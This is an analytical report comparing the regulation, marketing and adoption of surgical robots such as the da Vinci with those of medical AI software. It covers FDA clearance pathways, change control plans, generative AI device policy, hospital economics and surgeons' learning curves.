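1. In February 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, from the company Viz.ai. The software looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist.
2. In August 2018, the FDA cleared BriefCase, from the company Aidoc, with ContaCT as its predicate. BriefCase flagged scans with suspected bleeding in the brain.
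3. In 2019, the FDA cleared a version of BriefCase that flagged suspected blood clots in the lungs. Its predicate was the version for brain bleeds.

All three products bring an urgent scan to a doctor's attention sooner, so the FDA could treat their intended use as the same. But a program that is good at finding blocked brain arteries may be useless at finding lung clots. The FDA's special controls for this category therefore require performance tests for each new product.

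The tests do not check whether an earlier alert helps the patient. A benefit is very plausible for a blocked brain artery, because brain tissue dies within minutes and a specialist can remove the clot. It is less obvious for a lung clot in a stable patient who would have started blood thinners an hour later anyway. A new device in the chain can meet the accuracy requirement without anyone checking whether the alert helps as much with the new disease.

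The da Vinci SP's labeled uses expanded in a similar way, from urology to mastectomy, although the robot itself stayed the same. An AI developer usually has to train a new model for each new disease, and then show that model's accuracy as well as its benefit.

### Approving software changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for software that developers could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes as part of the original submission. The plan describes the changes, sets out how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their risks and benefits.

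Suppose a company sells software for reading mammograms and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from those scanners if the new version finds at least 90% of the cancers in a set of test images and wrongly flags at most 10% of the healthy breasts (these numbers are invented). The company can release a version that scores 92% and 9% to hospitals without another submission. It would need another submission to release a version that finds only 88% of the cancers, or one that reads ultrasound, which the plan does not cover.

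A fixed standard like this prevents the slow decline that can happen when each version only has to be about as good as the one before. As a further safeguard, US law requires a competitor that uses the product as a predicate to compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

If a company tries 20 retrained versions of its software on the same test images, one may pass by luck, or because the developers have gradually fitted the software to those images. Fresh test images reduce this risk, but somebody has to collect them and establish the right diagnoses.

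The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them, and issued its current guidance on plans for AI in August 2025. Few companies use them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that described the low uptake as a "missed opportunity". Public records mentioned a plan for only 12 of the 86 AI devices authorized in the second quarter of 2026.

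The plans are a good way to handle changes that the manufacturer intends and controls, but they do much less about performance drift from other causes. If a hospital starts treating older patients or changes how it records blood tests, the software's accuracy can fall even though nobody has changed the code. Detecting such a drop requires monitoring the device while it is in use.

When a product relies on another company's language model, the supplier may update or withdraw the model on its own schedule, and the device manufacturer may not know exactly what changed. A plan can require the manufacturer to retest before adopting a new model, but this only works if the old one remains available during the retesting.

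Finally, a plan cannot supply evidence that the original submission lacked. If the FDA cleared the mammogram software on accuracy alone, each later version will be tested only for accuracy too, and nobody will have learned whether the software prevents deaths from breast cancer.

### Software that escapes device review

Congress took several kinds of health software out of the FDA's device rules in 2016. Decision support is exempt if it meets four conditions:

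- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest to apply to modern AI. A program that quotes the guideline behind its advice may meet it, but a neural network that turns hundreds of measurements into a single risk score may not, because a doctor cannot check how it produced the score. A busy doctor may also accept the advice without reading the guideline, even when it is on the screen.

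In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible, since adding bad options to a list would not help anyone, but a single recommendation is easier to follow without thinking than a list.

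Note-writing software also usually falls outside device review because its stated purpose is documentation. This exemption is reasonable for a program that only transcribes what was said. It is harder to justify when the program selects which symptoms to include in a summary, since the next doctor may rely on that summary to choose a treatment.

Hospitals can also build their own models and use them on their own patients, in practice without FDA review. A model built in-house may fit local patients better than a bought one, but the quality of the testing depends on the hospital. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centers like hers examine AI tools closely, but that it is still unsettled who is responsible for keeping the tools accurate over time. A small hospital is unlikely to have the staff to examine them as closely.

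Some widely used software reached patients without FDA clearance and performed poorly. The electronic records company Epic offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A stricter review might have caught this, but only if it had included tests at hospitals other than those that supplied the training data.

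General chatbots are the gap in FDA review that affects the most people. The companies that run them do not market them for diagnosis or treatment, so the FDA does not review them as devices, even when people use them for those purposes. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Consumer features can also avoid review. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives users wellness recommendations and said the feature did not need an FDA submission.

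No public list covers all medical AI software. The 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, and the audits based on it, describe the part of medical AI that has had the most official scrutiny.

### Generative AI: an unsettled case

In September 2026, the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. But in June, the company UpDoc had announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

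Both statements may be defensible. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes a debate over whether UpDoc's language model is just an interface or makes the decisions. If the model only talks to the patient and conventional software calculates the dose, the product contains generative AI but the regulated function does not. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because a language model that misunderstands what a patient has eaten or taken can feed the wrong facts into a reliable calculation.

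The FDA is also letting some companies offer their products before authorization. Its TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate such devices. The paper states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. It sorts software by how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, and by how much the software does, which it grades in four steps. Lenz (2026) summarizes both measures of risk in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

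- It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as an explanation of what a blood test measures.
- It directs someone to act, for instance by telling a patient to go to an emergency room.
- It acts under a health professional's supervision, for instance by ordering a test that a doctor can cancel.
- It acts on its own, for instance by changing a patient's insulin dose.

The paper also proposes testing software somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. Testers usually run software on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. But a chatbot can receive so many different questions, and answer each in so many ways, that perhaps no sample is adequate. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based approach", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

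Under this approach, a product would first be tested on benchmarks, standard sets of questions and cases that measure its medical knowledge, analysis and safety. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could use stored data from real patients, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' ratings of the outputs, a silent trial (in which the system runs on live patient data but caregivers do not see its output) or a prospective study. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

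Testing the finished product is right, because the same model can behave very differently with different instructions and data. The comparison with doctors is weaker. A medical exam works partly because anyone who can answer hard questions about kidneys almost always has the basic abilities the exam does not cover. Software can pass the exam and then fail in ways no doctor would. Doctors also train for years under supervision before they practice alone.

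The clinical confirmation stage could make up for this, depending on which form the FDA requires. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for example, experts approved of most of the alerts they reviewed, but patients did not do measurably better. If companies can choose the easiest form, generative AI will reach the market with much the same evidence as the devices in the audits had.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The trade is reasonable when errors are easy to spot and do limited harm, but it is riskier otherwise, because important evidence can take a long time to arrive, as survival data did for the da Vinci.

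The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Businesses and health care providers disagreed mainly about how far the rules should reach and who should be responsible. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using two risk measures but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

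Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want responsibility for the safety and performance of these devices to rest with developers, who they say are best placed to evaluate them. This makes sense for the model itself, which a clinic cannot inspect. But a developer cannot easily see when a clinic has stopped reading the warnings, so providers have to keep some of the responsibility.

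Patient advocates who spoke to MedTech Dive wanted the FDA to go further and oversee general chatbots. The agency's discussion paper does not settle whether it should. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open which generative software counts as a device and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz argues that before the FDA discusses how to test these products, it should explain how developers are to define acceptable performance for software whose answers vary.

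Formal rules may take a while. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which covers a device's whole life, was still a draft in October 2026. According to Taylor, the agency has made it a priority to finish the guidance in fiscal 2027 and to draft guidance on generative AI. The 2025 draft includes a template for a public summary, with a "model card" that describes the software and its test results. If companies followed the template, they would close many of the gaps that Windecker and colleagues found, but the guidance will not be binding even when it is final.

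### European rules

A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, this requires a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that governments authorize to review devices. Software's risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, so software that could contribute to a death can be in the highest class.

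The manufacturer has to present a clinical evaluation of its own device. It can use data from an equivalent device, but equivalence is one way to supply clinical evidence, not the legal test. As written, this requirement is stricter than the 510(k) route.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for developers of high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's review. The requirements were originally due to apply to these devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. In December, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act under which most of the requirements would not apply to them directly.

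It is hard to tell whether the European system produces better evidence in practice. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark, so researchers cannot audit them as they have audited the devices on the FDA's list. Those audits found thin evidence for many American devices, and the evidence for European ones may be no better.

### Robots that act on their own

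Surgical robots and medical AI are starting to merge. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without a surgeon at the controls. However, the gallbladders came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

The FDA already allows some software to work without a doctor. In April 2018 it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a physician reviewing the image. If IDx-DR wrongly flags a healthy eye, a specialist can examine the patient and correct the mistake, whereas a surgical robot that cuts the wrong duct injures the patient before anyone can intervene.

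The FDA's December workshop covered autonomous robots. It would be difficult to find a predicate for a fully autonomous robot, because the da Vinci is intended to help a surgeon control instruments, not to decide where to cut. An autonomous robot would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval, with evidence that it recognizes unusual anatomy and stops when its uncertainty is high.

Surgical robots could also gain autonomy in small steps. A manufacturer might first add software that moves the camera to follow the surgeon's instruments, then software that suggests where to cut, and later software that ties a knot while the surgeon watches. Each version would resemble the last closely enough for the manufacturer to make a case for equivalence. By the end, the surgeon could be supervising an operation that the robot performs, even though the manufacturer had never asked the FDA to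 approve that change in any single submission.

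## Marketing, purchasing and the speed of adoption

After the FDA cleared Intuitive's da Vinci for sale, thousands of hospitals chose to buy one without waiting for trials. This made business sense for many of them because they needed to attract patients and surgeons, and insurers' payments did not depend on whether robotic operations had better results.

### How fast robotic surgery spread

Some of the best American figures come from a Michigan registry, for which trained nurses read surgeons' reports of their operations and record the technique used. Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick (2020), in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, used this registry to study 169,404 general surgery patients at 73 hospitals. The share of surgeons who used the robot rose from 8.7% in 2012 to 35.1% in 2018.

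Gynecologists had started earlier. Wright, Ananth and colleagues (2013), in *Robotically assisted vs laparoscopic hysterectomy among women with benign gynecologic disease*, studied 264,758 women who had a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) for a noncancerous condition. Marcus, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery*, counted operations in England using the national database of public hospital admissions, which leaves out private patients. The table gives the robotic share of each operation at the start and end of these three studies.

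| Operation | Where and when | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general surgery | Michigan, 2012–2018 | 1.8% | 15.1% |
| Groin hernia repair | Michigan, 2012–2018 | 0.7% | 28.8% |
| Gallbladder removal | Michigan, 2012–2018 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Hysterectomy, noncancerous disease | 441 US hospitals, 2007–2010 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Prostate removal | England, 2006–2014 | 5.8% | 62.7% |
| Partial kidney removal | England, 2006–2014 | 0.2% | 27.0% |
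| Abdominal hysterectomy | England, 2006–2014 | 0% | 1.4% |

English surgeons used the robot for most prostate removals but hardly any hysterectomies. Its price cannot explain the difference, and Marcus and colleagues suspect that the surgeons' own needs mattered more. The robot let many surgeons offer keyhole prostate removal when they otherwise could not, while a gynecologist who was already good at laparoscopic hysterectomy had less to gain from it.

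Robotic surgery grew quickly once a hospital had started using it. In Michigan, 23 hospitals began robotic general surgery during the study, and its share of their operations rose from 3.1% in the first year to 13.1% in the fourth. Laparoscopic surgery's share had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year at these hospitals, but it fell by 0.3 points a year after they began robotic surgery. Robotic surgery was therefore replacing some laparoscopic surgery, or at least being used on patients who would soon have had it. For groin hernias, it mainly replaced open surgery, which fell from 74% of repairs to 60%. The researchers did not adjust for differences between patients and could not measure the influence of marketing.

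Robotic surgery is still growing. Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci systems in 2025, according to Intuitive, and hospitals had 11,710 of the machines at the end of June 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Intuitive placed another 546 systems in the following quarter and that surgeons were performing more than 10,000 procedures a day.

### The manufacturer earns money from each operation

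Intuitive earns most of its revenue after it has delivered the robot. Intuitive (2026) reported revenue of $2.89 billion for the second quarter of 2026, with 60% from instruments and accessories, 24% from robots and 16% from service. Bannon (2026) reports in *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that 84% of third-quarter revenue was recurring.

Intuitive sold about $6.02 billion of instruments and accessories in 2025, or roughly $1,900 for each da Vinci operation. The amount per operation is actually a little lower, because the total includes supplies for Ion, its lung biopsy robot. An idle robot earns Intuitive a service fee and little else, so the company has a strong reason to help hospitals find patients for it.

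Intuitive marketed its surgical robots energetically. In Insurance Journal's *Marketing, Not Medicine, Boosts Robotic Surgery, Misrepesents Safety* (2013), a Bloomberg investigation, former Intuitive program manager Peter Carnegie said that hospitals that got a robot also got a marketing kit with material for radio spots, television clips and web pages. Sales staff played hospitals off against local rivals. At hospitals that already had one robot, they were "trained to drive conflicts" between surgeons over operating time so that administrators would feel pressure to buy a second.

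Carnegie left the company in 2010 and became a consultant on robotic surgery, so he had no obvious reason to criticize the robot. He called it a "monstrous leap" over earlier technology and saw nothing unethical in the tactics. Peter Dunn, who managed surgical services at Massachusetts General Hospital, was less forgiving. A sales manager once told him that a senior gynecologist could not get enough time on the hospital's robot, which turned out to be untrue. Intuitive responded that its marketing was fair and balanced and that it discussed risks and alternatives.

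### Why hospitals need to keep a robot busy

A hospital pays for its robot whether or not anyone uses it. In a 2013 statement reprinted in WBUR's *OB-GYNs* (2013), James Breeden, then president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), put the price at more than $1.7 million, plus $125,000 a year for maintenance and up to $2,000 per operation for single-use instruments.

Suppose a hospital spreads the $1.7 million price over eight years and every operation uses the full $2,000 of instruments. The price and maintenance then come to $337,500 a year. Both assumptions are invented, and the example ignores staff and operating room time.

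| | 100 operations a year | 400 operations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price and maintenance, per operation | $3,375 | $844 |
| Instruments, per operation | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total per operation | $5,375 | $2,844 |
| Total for the year | $537,500 | $1,137,500 |

Going from 100 to 400 robotic operations a year cuts the cost per operation by about half, but the hospital spends $600,000 more each year. If the extra 300 patients come from a competitor, each brings a full payment for surgery, and the robot may pay for itself. If they would have had laparoscopic surgery at the same hospital anyway, most of the $600,000 is an added cost.

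Real estimates of the break-even point are in this range. Rajesh Laungani, a urologist in Atlanta, calculated that one hospital needed about 270 robotic operations a year to break even, according to the trade magazine Managed Care. At that volume, a robotic prostate removal cost about $14,000 and an open one $17,000. His team was unusually fast, though, taking less than two hours when the national average was about four. *Unveiling the Chasm in Japanese robot-assisted surgery diffusion* (Natsume and Kano, 2026) cites an estimate of 150 to 300 operations for Japan.

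Prostate surgery alone rarely provides that many. The average hospital with a da Vinci did perhaps 50 to 75 robotic prostate removals a year, according to Rachel Klein, a consultant quoted in Managed Care. Klein said the hospital then tended to ask its other surgeons who would like to use the robot, and the gynecologists volunteered. Between 2011 and 2013, robotic hysterectomies in the United States rose by 36% to 191,000 a year, while robotic prostate removals fell by 20%.

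Something similar may have happened in Japan, where national insurance decides which robotic operations to cover. Natsume and Kano compared operations that gained coverage in 2018 with others in the same specialties that gained it in 2020. Surgeons used the robot for a larger share of the later group in the first year of coverage. In gynecology, for example, the first-year share was 6.7% for operations to lift a sagging vagina or uterus and 0.7% for hysterectomies, which gained coverage earlier. By 2020 many hospitals already had the machine and a trained team. Surgeons across the country had also become more familiar with robots by then, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from hospitals already having the machine.

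Leasing has since reduced the hospital's initial commitment. Intuitive placed 468 da Vinci systems in the second quarter of 2026. More than half were leased, and 131 had payments that depended on use. A hospital with a usage-based lease has less reason to find operations for an idle robot, because the manufacturer bears the loss instead.

### Competition for patients and surgeons

In a 2008 book chapter on the economics of robotic surgery, which Insurance Journal quotes, the Intuitive executive Ryan Rhodes and a colleague wrote that the robot's "primary investment value" to a hospital was "growing the hospital's market share with new surgical referrals". A hospital without a robot risked losing those referrals to a nearby hospital that had one.

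Surgeons were part of the competition too. Many younger surgeons had trained on the robot and wanted to keep using it, and established surgeons asked their hospitals to buy one. Paul MacKoul, a gynecologist in Maryland, could do a laparoscopic hysterectomy through two small cuts in 45 minutes. In 2011, he began losing business because gynecologists who used to refer patients for the laparoscopic operation had adopted the robot and were keeping those patients.

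Sheetz and colleagues cite research in which patients in highly competitive areas were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery as those in areas with little competition. Competitive areas are mostly cities, which also have more specialists and teaching hospitals, so this does not prove that competition was the cause.

England provides a rough check on the effect of marketing, because its public hospitals advertise far less than American hospitals. The robot still took over prostate removal there, so surgeons must have had other reasons to want it. But English gynecologists used the robot for only 1.4% of abdominal hysterectomies in 2014, while American gynecologists were already using it for 9.5% of hysterectomies in 2010. The English figure excludes vaginal operations, and including them would make the robotic share even smaller. Commercial pressure probably mattered most where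 surgeons already had a good alternative.

### Payment without proof of benefit

Insurers could have slowed adoption by asking for evidence. *Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2014) reports that American insurers generally paid the same for an operation whether it was open, laparoscopic or robotic. Some had paid extra for robotic surgery at first. Cigna, a large insurer, stopped doing so around 2007 because it had come to regard the robot as a standard part of surgery. Cigna did not require approval in advance and left the choice of technique to the doctor and patient.

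When a hospital receives the same payment for robotic and laparoscopic surgery, it has to cover the robot's instruments itself, so it loses money by using the robot on a patient who would otherwise have laparoscopic surgery. That loss may not limit the robot's use, because a hospital that bought one to attract surgeons can hardly tell them not to use it, and the surgeons do not pay for the instruments. Brent James, a specialist in health care quality at Intermountain Healthcare, asked whether doctors would recommend the same operation if they had to pay the extra cost themselves.

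Insurers also paid some of the robot's costs without noticing. One medical director said that when a surgeon new to the robot took six hours to remove a prostate, the insurer just paid for the extra operating room time and anesthesia.

Japan's insurance system did more to control the pace of adoption. It covered robotic prostate removal in 2012, added most other operations only from 2018, and tied payment for them to the laparoscopic rate. By fiscal year 2023, surgeons used the robot for 91.9% of prostate removals but less than 16% of hysterectomies. In a survey that Natsume and Kano cite, 94.1% of Japanese obstetricians and gynecologists named economics as the main barrier. The payment rules thus held back robotic hysterectomy, which has a good laparoscopic alternative, by making it unprofitable rather than by testing whether it helped patients.

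### What hospital websites told patients

In 2011, Jin, Makary and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined the websites of 400 US hospitals, 164 of which promoted robotic surgery. According to a summary in Managed Care, nearly nine in ten of those 164 claimed that robotic surgery was clinically superior, and about a third claimed better cancer outcomes, which no randomized trial had shown. None mentioned risks. Most (73%) used material from the manufacturer, and 33% linked directly to a manufacturer's site.

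A 2010 study from Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center also found unproven claims about preserving erections after prostate surgery, along with text copied from Intuitive. In 2012, researchers at Columbia University found that 44% of hospital websites promoted robotic gynecologic surgery and only 1.6% mentioned possible complications. A later study by Mirkin and colleagues found that 42% of the sites that promoted robotic surgery mentioned no risks, so more than half mentioned at least one. The studies sampled different hospitals, so the higher share may not reflect an improvement.

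Myriam Curet, then Intuitive's chief medical adviser, objected that the Johns Hopkins researchers had not compared robot marketing with hospitals' marketing of other devices. Her objection is fair if the question is whether Intuitive behaved worse than other companies, but the comparison makes no difference to a patient who reads that the robot is better for cancer and believes it.

None of these studies measured whether the websites changed patients' choices, but the wider publicity seems to have done so. According to the Associated Press (2013), doctors told Breeden that some patients demanded a robotic hysterectomy or said they would go elsewhere. MacKoul found that many patients thought the robot did the operating. In a 2008 study at Duke University, men who had robotic prostate surgery were more likely to be disappointed than men who had open surgery, although the two groups had similar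 results. Mirkin suggested that the men who had robotic surgery had expected more.

Oversight of these claims was weak. In 2013 the FDA had two full-time employees to review advertising for medical devices and more than 60 for prescription drugs. It did sometimes act. In 2011 it told Intuitive to stop promoting the robot for thyroid removal, a use the agency had not cleared. But much device advertising comes under general truth-in-advertising rules, and no regulator was likely to challenge a hospital for praising its own surgeons.

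### The 2013 dispute over hysterectomy

In March 2013, Breeden warned women to separate "the marketing hype from the reality". Breeden recommended vaginal hysterectomy whenever possible, because it needs no cut in the abdomen and costs least. Laparoscopic surgery was the second choice, and the robot was best kept for unusual and complex cases. Breeden estimated that using the robot for every hysterectomy would add between $960 million and $1.9 billion a year to US health spending.

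Breeden relied partly on the study by Wright and colleagues, which compared robotic and laparoscopic patients with similar recorded characteristics. Complications occurred in 5.5% of the robotic group and 5.3% of the laparoscopic group. Fewer robotic patients stayed in the hospital for more than two days (19.6% against 24.9%), but the robotic operation cost $2,189 more. Breeden went a little further than this evidence when he wrote that no good data proved the robot even as good as the alternatives, because the robot looked about equal on complications in the hospital.

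Thirty surgeons, many of them directors of robotic programs, sent an angry reply, reproduced in Business Wire's *Minimally Invasive Surgeons Group Responds to ACOG President's View on Robotic Surgery*. They argued that Breeden had chosen the wrong comparison, because for most women the realistic alternative to the robot was open surgery. Vaginal and laparoscopic hysterectomy had been available for decades, they said, but most gynecologists still could not offer them to even half their patients. The surgeons credited the robot with more than 100,000 additional keyhole hysterectomies in 2012 compared with 2005.

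The argument is good, and some figures support it. Charles Miller, a gynecologist writing in MDedge, estimated that half of US hysterectomies avoided open surgery by 2012, although only 18% were laparoscopic and 14% vaginal. Robotic surgery would account for most of the other hysterectomies that avoided open surgery.

But some of these women might have had laparoscopic surgery if there had been no robot. Wright and colleagues found that laparoscopic hysterectomy also grew, from 24.3% to 30.5% of the total in three years, and that open surgery declined even at hospitals that did no robotic hysterectomies. In England, the laparoscopic share of abdominal hysterectomies rose from 0.6% to 23.6% in eight years with almost no use of robots. Three-quarters were still open at the end of that period, however, so the robot may well have sped up the change in the United States.

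How many women benefited depends on what their own surgeons, or a colleague nearby, could have done without the robot. A woman whose gynecologist knew only open surgery probably gained from it, while one who would previously have been referred to MacKoul gained little and may have had more incisions. National totals cannot distinguish these two groups, and the letter did not explain the basis for its figure of 100,000.

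### Medical AI is already in most hospitals

By 2018, 55 of the 73 Michigan hospitals were doing robotic general surgery, 18 years after the FDA first cleared the da Vinci for performing surgery. Predictive AI has reached a similar share of US hospitals. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 71% reported using it within their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before. The survey figures cover risk prediction software but not most generative AI, such as note-writing software, which has spread since.

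Hospitals acquired robots and predictive models in very different ways, which the shares do not show. A hospital gets a robot after a committee has debated a seven-figure purchase. In the association's 2023 survey, about four in five of the hospitals that used predictive models had models from their electronic records supplier. Such a model already has access to the patient data and appears on screens that clinicians use all day. A hospital may be able to turn it on without signing a new contract, while a better product from another company is at a disadvantage because connecting it costs money. Epic's sepsis model, for example, spread along with the company's record system.

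Models that are easy to install can still be tested well, but in the 2023 survey only 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. A hospital that assumes its record supplier has tested a model is making much the same mistake as one that copied Intuitive's text onto its website.

Patients probably put less pressure on hospitals to buy AI than they did with the robot, because few people choose a hospital for its sepsis alerts. Competition for staff may be a stronger pressure. A doctor who has used note-writing software at one job will want it at the next, as young surgeons wanted the robot.

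Payment varies more for medical AI than it did for the robot. Most medical AI earns a hospital no separate fee, so the hospital has to gain in other ways, such as saving staff time. Note-writing software can also raise income by recording more diagnoses, which supports larger bills whether or not patients get better care. Insurers do pay extra for a few products. In 2020 Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for using ContaCT, the stroke alert software, for a limited period. It had also paid extra for early mammography software before anyone had shown that the software saved lives. A fee for each use gives hospitals a reason to use a tool more, whereas they were paid the same for an operation with or without the robot.

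### Accuracy claims and the Texas settlement

AI companies advertise mainly to hospitals. The case of Pieces Technologies suggests that hospitals, like patients, can struggle to judge advertising claims, although hospitals ought to be harder to mislead. The Dallas company sold generative AI that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that a language model has made up.

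The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. The company agreed that if it advertised such figures it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

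A hospital should have asked questions, because supporting a very low error rate requires checking a very large number of summaries. If checkers find no severe errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. Finding none in 1,000 summaries can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, checkers would have to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on who decided which errors were severe.

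The settlement relied on consumer protection law, so it did not matter whether the FDA regarded the product as a device. Federal regulators have used the same approach. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the sellers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming that the apps could assess melanoma risk from photographs of moles. This kind of enforcement can reach software that escapes device review, but it usually begins after customers have bought the product. It also punishes false claims rather than missing evidence, so a company that promises only to "support clinicians" may have made no claim specific enough to challenge.

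### Cheap software that hospitals can switch off

A surgical robot is expensive, so a hospital has a reason to spread its cost over more patients, including some who do not need it. Hospitals have less reason to do this with an AI model that costs four cents per patient, as AI Consult's did in Kenya, because the cost per patient is almost the same for 100 patients as for 400.

Hospitals can also reverse the decision to adopt an AI tool more easily than the decision to buy a robot. They can often turn the tool off the same day, or turn it on for half their clinicians, chosen at random, and compare the results. Hospitals could never test the robot this cheaply, and one that regrets buying it has lost most of the money it spent and may lose surgeons as well.

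Hospitals may find it harder than expected to stop using the tool. Staff get used to it, and a hospital that has scheduled more appointments because notes take less time cannot easily give it up. If the tool is part of the record system, administrators may not know which departments rely on it.

The low price also removes a safeguard, because a manager might approve the purchase without a meeting. At four cents per patient, using the software on 100,000 patients a year costs $4,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper test on the hospital's own patients would cost $50,000. The hospital may skip it because spending more than ten times the software's annual price on a test seems absurd, even though a missed diagnosis is just as harmful when the software is cheap.

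## Learning curves and harm to early patients

When a hospital bought a robot, its surgeons learned to use it partly by operating on patients. A learning curve is the change in results as a clinician or team gains experience with a new tool. Researchers still disagree about how much harm surgeons did to patients early in the learning curve for robotic surgery. Medical AI has a learning curve too, but results do not always improve with experience.

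### Speed, complications and cancer control

As surgeons learn robotic surgery, their speed improves first. They know the same day how long an operation took, and much of the early delay comes from attaching the robot's arms and arranging the room, which the whole team practices every time. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robotic gallbladder removal, found that operating times fall over the first several dozen cases and then approach laparoscopic times.

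Complication rates take longer to level off because serious complications are rare. A surgeon who injures one patient in 200 may do 100 operations without an injury, and so get no warning that anything is wrong. A surgeon also has to see unusual anatomy a few times to recognize it quickly, which can take many operations.

Surgeons take even longer to learn cancer control, because one who leaves some tumor behind may not find out for years. In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy*, Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007) studied open operations by 72 surgeons and estimated that cancer returned within five years in 17.9% of patients whose surgeon had done ten earlier operations and 10.7% of those whose surgeon had done 250. In a 2009 study of laparoscopic prostate removal, also led by Vickers, estimated recurrence was 17% when the surgeon had done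 ten earlier operations, 16% after 250 and 9% after 750. Surgeons may learn faster with the robot, since its wrist makes stitching easier, but neither study measured this.

A surgeon can be fast after 40 operations and still have a lot to learn about avoiding injuries and removing all of a cancer. A hospital that judges readiness by operating time will stop supervising surgeons too early. Learning curves also affect trials, which may compare beginners on the robot with experts at the older operation.

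### Prostate removal as the robot spread

In *Diffusion of Surgical Innovations, Patient Safety, and Minimally Invasive Radical Prostatectomy*, Parsons, Messer and colleagues (2014) looked for harm to patients during the first big expansion of robotic surgery. They used a national sample of US hospital stays from 2003 to 2009, representing 401,325 prostate removals. For each patient, they checked the billing codes for 16 kinds of largely preventable mishap. Accidental cuts and punctures made up most of the mishaps.

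Over the whole period, 1.3% of keyhole patients and 1.8% of open-surgery patients had at least one mishap. But the keyhole patients were healthier, and after adjustment the difference disappeared (odds ratio 1.01). In 2005, however, the adjusted odds of a mishap were twice as high with keyhole surgery as with open surgery (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7).

Keyhole surgery's share of prostate removals passed 10% in 2006, and Parsons and colleagues suggest that the harm came as the technique spread from expert pioneers to less well-trained surgeons. Harm rose at teaching hospitals in 2005. Other hospitals, which adopted the robot later, had a similar rise in 2007, but it was not statistically significant.

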